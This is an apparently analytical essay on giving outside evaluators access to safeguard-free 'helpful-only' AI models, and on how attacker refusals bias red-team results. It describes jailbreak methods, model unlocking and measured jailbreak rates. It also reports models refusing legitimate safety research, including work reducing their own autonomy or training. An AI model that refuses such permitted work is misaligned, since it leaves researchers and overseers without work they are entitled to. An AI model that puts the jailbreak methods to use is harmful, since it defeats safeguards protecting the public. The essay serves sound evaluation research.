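Hurel and colleagues themselves want something in between. Their paper came out of a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, which consulted 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and civil society, with support from Google. They conclude that outside access "requires not a blanket restriction but a shared, risk-informed framework". They are writing about access in general and don't treat helpful-only models as a separate case, but their reasoning extends to them:

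1. The risk depends on what an evaluator can do with a model, for how long, and whether anyone would notice misuse.
2. Most evaluations need only one area of risk and a limited time.
3. The developer can host the model, restrict it to that area and record how the evaluator uses it.

Therefore, a vetted evaluator should get the access that its task requires and no more.

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a new model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The developer runs the helpful-only version on its own servers and leaves the biology and cybersecurity classifiers on. It checks the evaluator's security and gives named staff access keys that expire after four weeks. The evaluator can query the model but doesn't receive its weights. The developer logs every session, and the evaluator must report any serious discovery within an agreed number of hours.

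Hurel and colleagues recommend almost every part of this arrangement, including connections limited to a defined task, session logs and credentials that expire automatically. Charnock and colleagues favour similar measures. GovAI's researchers suggest that evaluators testing for abilities useful in cyberattacks or biological misuse could work at the developer's office instead. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI has much the same form but focuses on alignment.

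In the inequality, task limits are meant to reduce q and L while keeping most of p. They probably reduce the harm from a stolen key, which would open only one subject for a few weeks. They protect less against a dishonest tester. An evaluator whose job is to ask for advice on nerve agents will fill the log with such requests, whatever they intend to do with the answers. The log would help investigators afterwards and might deter someone who knows it carries their name, but it could easily fail to stop the misuse in time.

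Hurel and colleagues rate sending questions to a model as one of the least risky kinds of access overall, with a medium risk that someone will use the model to do real harm. Their ratings, like Charnock and colleagues' access levels, probably understate the danger of a helpful-only model's answers.

Logs also create a problem for honest evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators have secrets of their own, above all their test questions. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in the training data of its next model, which would then do well on the test without being any safer. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues define the resulting conflict with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E the information and access that the evaluator requires. Let P_E and R_M be the corresponding sets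 with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem when

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅.

A helpful-only model belongs to the first overlap, since the developer wants to restrict it and the evaluator needs it. The test questions belong to the second if the developer insists on reading the logs. OpenAI has sometimes given up this access. For its GPT-5 evaluations, it offered assessors "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it would not keep their data. That protects the test, but it also removes the record that task-limited access relies on. Bucknall and colleagues look to cryptography and special hardware for a solution. A simpler one might be to leave sealed logs with a third party, who would open them only if there were grounds to suspect misuse.

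GovAI's researchers warn that overly tight limits could prevent evaluators from following up unexpected findings. For example, an evaluator testing a model on chemistry might notice that it is unusually good at deceiving suppliers, but have no permission to investigate further. In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI has the final say on any request to do so. The developer also has to find staff to set up and supervise each arrangement. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack people with the necessary experience, or those people may be busy.

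### Who chooses the testers

Both broad and task-limited access require somebody to decide which evaluators are fit to have the models. At present, the developer decides. One objection to this is that a company choosing its own testers can favour lenient ones.

It could do so without meaning to. Suppose a company works with ten evaluators, two of which publish harsh reports. If the company is slightly less likely to invite those two back, its group of evaluators will become more lenient over the years, even though it never asks anyone to change a finding. Evaluators can anticipate this. GovAI's researchers warn that evaluators may soften their conclusions if they depend on the developer for future work, and that developers may be more willing to commission a review when they expect good results. METR's decision to leave some unflattering claims out of its risk report shows a similar pressure.

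Helpful-only models make the problem worse because hardly anyone else can repeat a test on them, so a lenient report is much harder to expose than one on a public product. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need continuing access to the same model, partly so that they can replicate results and prevent developers from reporting only the best runs. A company could also turn away a harsh critic by saying, truthfully, that every extra holder of the model is a security risk.

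There is little evidence that developers have picked lenient testers. Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI's embedded programme but calls its four partners credible and notes that nobody forced the company to invite them. But OpenAI chose the four, and it had already published its own list of what assessors should test. The programme has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which typically delay an evaluator's move to a company it has assessed or to a competitor. These rules make a chosen evaluator more trustworthy, but the company still does the choosing.

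One reply is that an outside licensing body could choose the evaluators. It would examine their skills, security and conflicts of interest, and it could withdraw a licence from anyone who broke the rules. Publishing a list of approved evaluators would not be enough, because a developer could still pick the most lenient one. Illinois's new AI law has this weakness. GovAI's researchers quote its requirement that large developers "annually retain a third party" to audit them, so each company hires its own auditor.

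A stronger body would assign evaluators to developers. GovAI's researchers mention a precedent in nuclear power, where the US regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. But even strict systems give the inspected party some say. A country can refuse individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect its industrial secrets. A licensing body for AI evaluators could likewise let a developer object to a particular evaluator, provided the developer gave reasons and the body made the final decision.

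Licensing would have difficulties of its own. Few people have the skills to test these models, and many of them have worked for a developer or may want to. GovAI's researchers think that excluding everyone with such connections would be impractical, so a licensing body would have to manage conflicts of interest rather than avoid them. The industry or politicians could also put pressure on it. Someone who wants the models to stay with developers and governments could object even if the body chose well, because every licence would create another holder.

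### The factual questions behind the disagreement

People could agree on all the facts and still differ about how much risk is acceptable. But much of the disagreement depends on five questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. How much do refusals weaken an automated attacker? If an ordinary model attacks nearly as well as a helpful-only one, evaluators lose little by going without, and there is not much reason to lend them one for this job.
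2. Can other models take its place? Refusals might be a serious handicap and still not justify access, if evaluators can get equally good attacks from an unlocked open-weight model or a product with fewer filters.
3. What do refusals hide when the model itself is the target? If evaluators can reliably get past them by other means, a helpful-only model mainly saves time. If they can't, tests of the public version will make some models look safer than they are.
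4. How safely do evaluators handle models without safeguards? Frequent accidents would favour custody or tight limits. The 2026 incidents are the main evidence, but developers' own tests caused several of them, so they also bear on whether a developer is a safe holder.
5. Does licensing work? Governments have licensed research with banned drugs and dangerous pathogens for decades. A good record would support giving more evaluators access under a licence, while frequent thefts, accidents or long delays for honest researchers would count against it.

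## How much refusals weaken an automated attacker

An ordinary chat model can fail as an attacker because it refuses the task. Researchers have measured refusal rates from zero to about 85%, depending on the model, the subject and how they presented the request. Even a high rate doesn't necessarily ruin a test, because the tester can easily ask again. Refusals do more damage when nobody notices them or when they are concentrated in the subjects that most need testing. They can also prevent testers from using the most capable models as attackers, leaving only the models that comply.

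### Lost attempts

When an attacker refuses, the target receives no attack. A program that logs the round anyway will credit the target with another successful defence.

GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary trials for *ADVERSA*, an independent researcher's study of how chat models hold up over long conversations (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026). Owiredu-Ashley gives no sample size, and GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the figure is a better guide to how bad the problem can get than to how current models behave.

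Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a tester makes 1,000 attempts against a target and none succeeds. The tester wants to know how high the true success rate could still be. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

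With 1,000 attempts, the bound is 0.3%. But if the attacker refused 850 times, the target faced only 150 attacks, and the bound is 3/150, or 2%. The difference matters if a real attacker can keep trying. Over 100 attempts, a success rate of 0.3% gives a 26% chance of getting through at least once, and a rate of 2% gives 87%.

The tester can correct this result by counting only genuine attacks and making more requests. If the attacker refuses a share r of requests at random, each genuine attack takes 1/(1 − r) requests on average. To get 1,000 attacks, the tester needs about 6,700 requests at a refusal rate of 85% and about 1,330 at 25%. Generating attack prompts takes few resources, so many testers could make even the larger number of requests.

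A 25% refusal rate did little visible harm in one training experiment. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a single model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrote harmful and harmless requests to make them harder to judge, and the defender answered them. The training rewarded each role at the other's expense.

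Liu and colleagues then sampled between 3,000 and 5,000 rewrites from each of several models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, refused 25.27% of the time (1,144 of 4,527). An unlocked version of the same model refused 7.21% of the time (339 of 4,705), and three Qwen 2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba each refused at most 0.11% of the time. One version of Llama declined to rephrase a question about the causes of the Khmer Rouge's rise. The attacker and defender share the same weights, so training the defender to refuse can make the attacker refuse too, which probably explains why the unlocked version still refused sometimes.

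Llama nevertheless became much harder to attack. On one set of disguised harmful requests, its rate of harmful answers fell from 67.5% to 21.4%. It improved by an average of 45% across the safety tests, compared with 33% to 45% for the Qwen models, whose attackers almost never refused. Liu and colleagues also compared two saved versions of Llama. The version whose attacker had started refusing was slightly safer than the one whose attacker hadn't, though the difference was within the normal variation between versions. Llama might have improved more with an attacker that never refused, but the refusals seem mostly to have wasted computing time.

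Refusals don't always occur at random, however. For the main experiment in *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley trained a larger Llama model to write attacks without refusing and had it attack Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. It pursued five harmful goals against each target, with one conversation of up to ten rounds per goal. The attacker still refused three times, each time against Gemini when the goal was malicious code. One possible explanation is that the attacker reads the target's replies before writing its next message, and something in Gemini's refusals triggered what remained of the attacker's own refusal training.

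Gemini gave in once in five conversations and Claude twice, but Owiredu-Ashley warns against comparing the two because Gemini faced fewer attacks. The paper puts the loss at three of ten possible turns. That seems too high, since Gemini's five conversations averaged 8.2 rounds, or 41 in all, and three turns out of 41 is about 7%. With only one conversation for each goal, chance could easily explain the gap between the models. The problem would matter more in a larger study. If a target's firm refusals cause the attacker to make fewer attacks, the target gets credit for resisting attacks it never faced, and the error favors the models that refuse most firmly.

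### Attacks that only look like attacks

When an attacker accepts the task and then writes something harmless, the failure is harder to notice than a plain refusal, which is easy to find in a log.

*ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems. Its automated attacker plans several turns ahead, records what has worked, and returns to an earlier point in the conversation when an attack stalls. With Llama 3.3 70B in this role, the attacker produced a usable attack for only 16, 21 and 17 of 100 harmful goals against three small target models. The attacks it completed were typically weak.

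Sometimes Llama refused outright and ignored the format the program required, which stopped the run. At other times it filled in every field correctly but held a long conversation with the target without attempting an attack. Rahman and colleagues could deal with the first problem by enforcing the format. They worked extensively on the instructions to reduce the second, but couldn't reduce it enough to make Llama usable across the full set of goals.

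A judge that reads only the target's replies would see harmless answers and conclude that the target had resisted. In the illustration above, the tester knew about the 850 refusals. If 100 of the remaining 150 attempts were empty conversations, only 50 would be real attacks and the upper bound would rise to about 6%, but the tester could not tell this from the number of refusals.

Removing an attacker's refusals does not guarantee genuine attacks either. During development, Owiredu-Ashley's specially trained attacker began losing track of its goal and copying the target's friendly tone after about 15 turns. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley attributes this drift to training on single messages rather than long conversations, and reduced it by limiting conversations to ten rounds and telling the attacker to stay on its goal. A developer's helpful-only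 model may have had better training for long conversations, but evaluators would still need to check that it was attacking.

Developers can also weaken a model's answers without making it refuse. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card disclosed that for some requests about advanced AI development, users would get help from a less capable model without knowing it (Fortune, 2026). The restriction covered work such as building training infrastructure, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that such work is hard to separate from other AI research, including much safety research. After a backlash, Anthropic apologised and said it would make these safeguards visible, in a statement to WIRED quoted by Willison (2026).

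There is no evidence that this policy affected any red teaming. But an outside tester would find it very difficult to detect a hidden downgrade of an attacker, because the attacks would still arrive on time and in the right format. They would succeed less often, which would make the target look stronger.

Testers can catch many empty attacks by judging the attacker's messages as well as the target's replies. Liu and colleagues did a version of this during training, using a classifier to check that harmful requests stayed harmful after rewriting and harmless ones stayed harmless. When they trained an attacker alone against a fixed target, eventually only about 60% of its rewrites passed, although its success rate stayed high. Those failures came from optimizing for reward rather than from refusals, but a similar check would help expose disguised refusals. It wouldn't reveal an on-topic attack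 that was weaker than the model could have written.

### Gaps in the most dangerous subjects

Averages can hide the subjects an attacker won't touch. *RefusalBench* (2026) gives an idea of how large these gaps could be. In May 2026 its researchers put the same prompts about biological research to 19 leading models, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. For five of the models, they also published results under five different framings of the prompts:

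| Model | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 87.2% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | 31.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused at least 83% even of the prompts that the researchers classed as benign. None of the models was playing the attacker, so these figures don't measure how often an attacker would refuse. But an attacker working on biology has to read and write similar material, and a model that won't answer a benign question about a virus seems unlikely to help test whether another model will answer a dangerous one.

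The source of the refusals also matters. In *RefusalBench*, 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code, which suggests that a filter around the model produced most of them, rather than the model itself. If so, a helpful-only version would be blocked just as often unless Anthropic also turned off its biology classifiers. Malicious code is different, since Mythos 5.1 refused about 90% of such requests even without its production safeguards. Evaluators may therefore have to ask for different changes to the attacker for biology and for malware.

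A second invented example shows how an average can mislead. A tester makes 500 attempts on fraud and 500 on nerve agents, and none succeeds. The attacker refuses 10% of the fraud requests and 98% of the nerve agent requests, leaving 450 genuine attacks on fraud and 10 on nerve agents. The tester correctly leaves out the refusals and calculates an upper bound on the success rate of about 0.7% from the remaining 460 attacks. That bound is fair for fraud, but ten failures on nerve agents are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%.

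More attempts may not help much. The calculation for lost attempts assumed that the attacker was as likely to accept a second request as the first. If it refuses nearly everything about nerve agents, it will mostly refuse again, and the few requests it accepts will tend to be the mildest, so the tester ends up with more of the least dangerous attacks.

Security workers have a similar complaint. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, calls it "defensive refusal bias" when models refuse legitimate cyber defenders, often because of particular words in their requests. It argues that attackers face no equivalent constraints. That claim is fair for attackers who use unlocked models, but too strong for criminals who use the same public products as defenders, since those products refuse them too.

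### Choosing an attacker because it complies

Testers usually switch models when they get too many refusals. Rahman and colleagues tried several and found that only the Qwen 3 family consistently complied with all 100 harmful goals in their main test set. Most of the others refused even when the instructions said explicitly that the task was red teaming. That left the researchers with another company's open-weight models as the attacker, even though four of the five were affiliated with Amazon, which makes its own models.

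The attackers were three Qwen 3 models, the largest with 32 billion weights, and they were still effective. Against GPT-5.5, which had written safety instructions but none of the extra filters companies often add, the attacker achieved severe violations on 61% of the goals in one test set and 60% in another. A developer could learn a great deal from those failures. But the attacker's ability mattered. Averaged over the targets, the Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights succeeded on 65% of goals and the one with 8 billion on 76%.

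Rahman and colleagues therefore see the limited choice of attackers as the main limit on how far their results apply. A low success rate would be the hardest result to interpret, because a stronger attacker might still break a target that withstands a small Qwen model. Separate research on the ability gap between attacker and target is relevant to how much evaluators lose by using a substitute attacker.

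Models that refuse to help with red teaming can already have the skill to do it very well. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) note that strong models often refused, so earlier researchers relied on private uncensored models or less capable open-weight ones. When Kritz and colleagues got refusal-trained models to cooperate, one matched expert human red teamers against GPT-4o.

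The researchers managed without special access, which can be read as an argument against granting it, but some of their attackers later went back to refusing. A testing programme that needs comparable results from year to year can't rely on a method that depends on a flaw in a model's refusal training, because the method may stop working whenever the developer fixes the flaw.

Rahman and colleagues considered removing the refusals from an open-weight model, but didn't because they lacked the time and thought such work belonged in a controlled setting. They call for shared red-teaming infrastructure that lets researchers test leading systems under access restrictions, rather than wide release of offensive tools. Their proposal resembles the case for task-by-task access to a helpful-only attacker, although they don't ask for helpful-only models by name.

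### A study with no lasting refusals

The strongest evidence that ordinary models will cooperate comes from a hacking study, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026). Erdem had four models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen coding model) attack a decoy server that ran three deliberately insecure services. Each model made 100 attempts, choosing commands and using the results to decide what to do next. In all 400 runs, Erdem found no refusal that persisted after one reminder that the test was authorised.

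Claude did not refuse in any of its 100 runs, although Erdem originally reported that it refused 42% of the time. The program had recorded most failed calls to Anthropic's service as refusals, and a later audit of the full logs showed that all 91 of Claude's apparent refusals were messages saying the service was overloaded. The outage cut short 39 runs. Claude broke into all three target services in each of the other 61.

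This researcher overcounted refusals by including technical failures, while the tester in the first illustration undercounted them by mistaking them for the target's resistance. Both mistakes are reasons to read the logs before publishing a rate. The researcher's mistake is also a reason for some caution about GPT-4's 85%, which Owiredu-Ashley reports without a breakdown.

Erdem's result doesn't contradict those of Rahman and colleagues, because the tasks were so different. Erdem's models ran standard security tools against a practice machine, which is routine work for security professionals, and their instructions presented this as an authorised test and listed its stages. The models in *ATTCK-R* had to write messages designed to draw out defamation, malware or other harmful material, which is much closer to what refusal training targets. Erdem also didn't test the models without the authorised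 framing for comparison, and all four were already old or small at the time of the study in March 2026.

Stating good intentions doesn't reliably prevent refusals, either. It failed with most of the models Rahman and colleagues tried. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small experiment in which four models were asked to turn harmful requests into safe paraphrases. Saying the work was for AI safety research made some of them refuse more often, though the task was harmless. Those models, from the Claude 3 and Gemini 2.5 generations, are old too, and newer ones may respond differently.

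### When the task is AI safety research

More recent models have also refused to help with safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety work at a simulated AI company. It found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in research that their responses described as inappropriate or concerning. The paper does not report frequent refusals by the other two models, GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1.

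Most of these refusals seemed to be due to the purpose of the research. The two models often declined to help with work that would reduce a model's autonomy or that contributed directly to their own training. Letting them reason before answering made hardly any difference for Sonnet and reduced Opus's refusals only slightly. These tasks involved changing or monitoring models rather than attacking them, so the results don't give a refusal rate for red teaming. But they show that a model can refuse safety work because of its purpose, even when the request doesn't mention weapons or crime.

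In the same study, a refusal-trained model did an attacker's job well. The tests required an automated investigator, like the one Anthropic used on Mythos 5.1. Souly and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5 throughout because it had performed best in their early trials, even though it often refused safety research when it was the target.

This is probably because the scenarios resembled ordinary office work at an AI company. An investigator doesn't have to write anything harmful to set up a situation in which the target might cheat on an experiment. Testers who study deception or sabotage may therefore need a helpful-only attacker much less than those who study weapons or malware.

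None of these studies gives an attacker refusal rate for a flagship model released in the second half of 2026. The closest evidence comes from models at least one generation older, and refusals have neither risen nor fallen steadily from one model to the next. For example, Sonnet 4.5 refused safety research more than the older Opus 4.1 did.

### When refusals raise the cost and when they bias the result

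A tester can make up for refusals by discarding them and running more attempts, provided that the refusals are identifiable and fall roughly at random across subjects and targets, and that the remaining attacks are at full strength. Liu and colleagues' training seems to have come close to meeting these conditions, since Llama's refusals were recognisable and there were plenty of other attacks to learn from.

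A tester can still correct a biased result if the refusals are visible but uneven. Reporting the number of genuine attacks for each subject and target would show readers, for example, that a claim about nerve agents rested on ten attempts. The tester would still need a different attacker to make the missing attacks. Disguised refusals are worse because they don't show up in the figures. If a study counts a conversation with no genuine attack as a successful defence, readers can't correct the error without seeing the attacker's messages.

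How much refusals matter also depends on the evaluator's goal. A successful attack reveals a real weakness no matter how many times the attacker refused beforehand, so evaluators looking for flaws to fix can often use an attacker that refuses. Evaluators asked to certify that a product is safe have a much greater need for an attacker that doesn't refuse, because failed attacks are strong evidence of safety only if the attacks were good.

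The most useful experiment would give the same attacker task to two versions of one strong model, with and without refusal training, and compare how often their attacks succeed. Rahman and colleagues suggest a broader experiment that varies the attacker and measures both its willingness and its success, but they leave it for future work. A developer could run the comparison most easily because it has both versions. Anthropic used both the ordinary Mythos 5 and a helpful-only variant as investigators before it released Mythos 5.1, so comparing how often each one declined and what each one found would be a good place to start.

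## Whether other attackers can take its place

Evaluators who can't get a helpful-only frontier model have four main alternatives. They can unlock an open-weight model, train a small model to attack, find an ordinary frontier model that will cooperate, or leave the attacking to the developer. How well each works depends largely on how capable the substitute attacker is.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

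Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, measured how much an attacker's ability matters. They unlocked 22 open-weight models so that refusals would not affect the results, then used them to attack ordinary versions of the same models and several closed ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Attackers tried 50 harmful requests from HarmBench with up to four published attack methods, making 24 or 25 attempts per request with each method. A request counted as a success if any attempt worked, and each pair received the score of its best method.

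The researchers measured each model's ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success across all targets rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Models with high scores were also harder to break. For any one target, success depended mostly on the gap between the attacker's score and the target's, and it dropped sharply once the target's score was higher.

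The formula for this uses the logit, which turns a share p into ln(p/(1 − p)). The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 89% to 99% on the exam counts for more than a rise from 20% to 30%. The gap is the attacker's logit score minus the target's, and

logit(success) = k × gap + b.

Panfilov and colleagues forecast how attacks will fare against future models using median values of k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. The strongest attacker in the study scored 0.62. Against a target that scores 0.85, the gap in logits is 0.490 − 1.735 = −1.245. The formula gives 1.73 × (−1.245) − 0.79 = −2.94, which converts to a success rate of about 5%. An attacker as capable as the target has a gap of zero and succeeds about 31% of the time.

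These percentages may be too low. An appendix to the same paper lists a separate k and b for each target, and b is positive for 19 of the 23 targets that follow the general trend, including all five closed models. The medians of those fits are k = 1.45 and b = 1.23, which would put the success rate of an attacker as capable as its target at 77%. That better fits the researchers' description of an attacker as "highly effective" while it matches or exceeds its target. The discrepancy may arise because −0.79 is the gap at which success reaches 50%, rather than the value of b.

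| Attacker's score, against a target at 0.85 | Success with k = 1.73, b = −0.79 | Success with k = 1.45, b = 1.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 5% | 36% |
| 0.75 | 13% | 58% |
| 0.85 | 31% | 77% |

The weaker attacker succeeds on about a sixth as many requests as an equal attacker in the first column and about half as many in the second. The benefit of a stronger attacker, measured in odds, doesn't depend on b. With k at 1.73, closing the gap multiplies the odds of success by about 8.6.

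The formula is at best a rough guide for late-2026 models. The newest targets in the study date from early 2025, and the fit is poorest for the closed models, which matter most to evaluators. The curve explains only about 30% of the variation in success for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with around 80% for most of the Qwen models. Every closed target also outscored every attacker, so any estimate of how an equally capable attacker would do against them is an extrapolation.

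An exam score is also an indirect measure of how well a model attacks or resists attack. Four early Llama models resisted even far more capable attackers, probably because of Meta's safety training, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the general trend. The four attack methods don't cover everything a person might try, and a better method could shift the whole curve. But the basic pattern held when the researchers repeated one method with a different set of harmful requests.

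In a side experiment, a more capable judge was better at choosing the most promising attack, but it made almost no difference when the researchers checked all 25 attempts afterwards. An evaluator can therefore use a cheaper judge during the attack and spend the savings on the attacker.

### Unlocked open-weight models

Unlocking a model did little damage to its general knowledge. None of the 22 models' scores on MMLU-Pro changed by more than 4 points. Unlocking did more damage to instruction following. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions, two Qwen models lost 18 points each, while Llama 3.3 70B lost none.

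This loss matters because an attacker has to follow a plan and put its messages in a format the program can read. Panfilov and colleagues counted badly formatted attempts as failures. They also found that unlocked models often answered the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get the target to answer it, and needed further training to stop. The smallest models often became incoherent or repetitive.

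An unlocked model may also comply less than its name suggests. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) tested a publicly available unlocked version of Google's Gemma 4 12B on harmful and harmless questions. Graders found harmful help in 470 of 663 judgments (71%), compared with 26 for Google's official release. In the other 29%, the unlocked model may have kept some refusals, or its answers may have been too poor to help anyone. An evaluator would want to know which before using it as an attacker.

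The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, but it is hard to say how much weaker this makes them as attackers, because Panfilov and colleagues used open-weight models that are now several generations old, and Rahman and colleagues used newer Qwen models but had no frontier attacker to compare them with. The gap is likely to be widest just before a major release, when outside testing is most useful, because the new model is ahead of anything an evaluator can download.

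Some evaluators might still choose an open-weight attacker because criminals can download the same models, so the test fairly imitates what they could do today. But a product stays on the market while open-weight models improve. Reading down the table shows how the risk to an unchanged target grows as attackers become more capable. Panfilov and colleagues recommend testing existing products again whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears. A helpful-only frontier attacker could give an earlier warning, because it would show roughly what criminals will be able to do once their models reach the same level.

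### What outsiders found in Anthropic's models

A study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence shows how far an outside laboratory can get with unlocked models and open-source software. The first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, appeared in June 2026. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) later added Fable 5.1 and a stricter set of judges.

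Franco ran unlocked Qwen models on local hardware and had them pursue 7,826 harmful goals using up to four kinds of attack. The most elaborate was a tree search, in which the attacker writes several versions of a request, keeps the most promising and develops those further. When an automated scorer flagged an apparent success, five judges from different companies reviewed the answer, and it counted as a success only if at least four found it harmful.

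| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting of one request | 7.66% (incomplete) | 4.70% (incomplete) | Not run |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encoding | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

These attacks produced 3,217 confirmed harmful answers across the three models without guidance from a human expert. The attacking models had only 27 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models have. Someone who only wanted to show that Anthropic's models can still fail would not have needed a helpful-only frontier model.

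The rates are less informative about how many flaws remain. Franco calls them lower bounds because the judges saw only the answers the scorer had flagged. The judges could throw out false alarms but could not recover successes the scorer had missed. A software fault also stopped the repeated-rewriting attack on Fable 5 after 27 of the 55 types of harm, and Franco abandoned the same attack on Fable 5.1 because of its cost.

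A weak attacker is another reason to read the rates as lower bounds, though Franco doesn't measure its effect. Most tree-search successes came in the first or second round, and Franco concludes that further rounds would add little. That may be true of these attackers, but a more capable model might make better use of a third or fourth round. However, Franco tested the models without the extra monitoring and filters a company might add, so a finished product could resist attacks better than the table suggests.

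The choice of judges also affected the measured success rate. In the June version, which used a majority of three judges, the strongest attack broke Opus 4.8 on about 11% of goals, compared with 8.52% under the new rules. One of the original judges had agreed with nearly everything the scorer flagged.

Changing attackers between tests can make it hard to compare how well models resist attack. In Franco's tests, two kinds of attack that both models faced had a combined success rate of 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. Franco had switched attackers between the two rounds because the first was no longer the strongest available. The newer model may be easier to break, but part of the increase could come from the better attacker.

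Franco thinks the direction of the change is probably right but is uncertain about its size. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer Qwen model would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so. Evaluators who follow a developer's models over several years will keep running into this problem, whether their attackers come from Alibaba or from the developer. The simplest remedy is to keep the old attacker and run it alongside the new one for at least one round.

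### Small models trained to attack

An evaluator could also make up for a small model's lack of general ability by training it for red teaming. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA did this with Qwen3-8B in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). They started from a model that had been through safety training to see whether such a model could become an effective attacker.

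They trained a small attacker model with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and a reward makes the better ones more likely. A larger Qwen model first turned each attack goal into specific examples and wrote a marking scheme for it. The small model then wrote attacks, a target answered them, and a judge applied the marking scheme. The attacker received a low reward if the program couldn't read its output, a slightly higher one for a readable attack that failed, and a high one for an attack that worked.

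The trained attacker did better than the original Qwen3-8B, including on goals the researchers had held out of training. They measured success on those goals with separate detection software that the attacker had never trained against, so it couldn't have done well just by learning to exploit flaws in the judge used in training. An evaluator testing for a new kind of harm might therefore be able to describe it in plain language and use the attacker straight away.

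But Padmakumar and colleagues tested their attackers only against Qwen3-8B itself and Google's Gemma 3 12B. Both are small open-weight models, so the results provide little evidence about whether a trained attacker could break a frontier model. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that training might produce a weak model that attacks far better than its exam score predicts, which their formula would miss. They also point out that attackers trained against one target have often done poorly against newer ones.

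Training an attacker directly against a frontier model would be harder. Padmakumar and colleagues generated more than 36,000 training prompts, and an outsider who sent a closed model that many attacks would run up a large bill and probably lose their account. An evaluator would need the developer's permission, and with that much cooperation might prefer to borrow a finished attacker.

### Frontier models that agree to help

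Evaluators may not need an unlocked model if a frontier model will do authorised work with its safeguards on. The evidence is encouraging for some tasks. The hacking models in Erdem's study all cooperated, and Kritz and colleagues got a refusal-trained attacker to match expert human testers. A verified account can further reduce interruptions from safeguards. When the model cooperates, the evaluator gets a more capable attacker than an open-weight model and avoids the damage that unlocking can do.

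Skye and Eam's experiment shows what such a model can do, although they used it for defence. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to restore safe behaviour to the unlocked Gemma model. Over 12 hours, it wrote training examples, trained successive versions and tested the results. The best version gave harmful help in one of the 663 judgments, though it also refused more harmless requests than the official release.

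To do this, GPT-6.1 Sol had to work with harmful questions and study a model that answered them. But Skye and Eam left biological and medical material out of their tests because they expected it to trigger safeguards. They could still draw conclusions about Gemma's behaviour on other subjects. An evaluator testing whether a product protects against biological weapons could not leave out biological material, because that is what the test is about.

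A cooperative frontier model is therefore most useful for fraud, deception, ordinary security work and other subjects that its safeguards restrict only lightly. For the most dangerous subjects, evaluators would probably have to either combine it with an unlocked model and accept weaker attacks, or ask the developer to relax the safeguards during the test.

### Tests run by the developer

Developers can already use their best models as attackers, and in October 2026 Anthropic reported strong results from doing so. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes an automated red-teaming system that attacked the classifiers guarding its models against requests about biological weapons. This is apparently the system Anthropic later presented as Anvil. According to Skye and Eam, Anvil uses Claude to search for ways past the safeguards on Anthropic's models and to design better safeguards.

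Anthropic compared the system with participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find weaknesses. It tested eight questions from bounties held between April 20 and September 11, 2026, against each of three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

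The bounty hunters were a serious comparison group. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts reports of universal jailbreaks from approved participants and gives them free access to a model for testing. Anthropic aimed to outperform the combined work of the programme's hundreds of participants by January 2027, and did so more than two months early.

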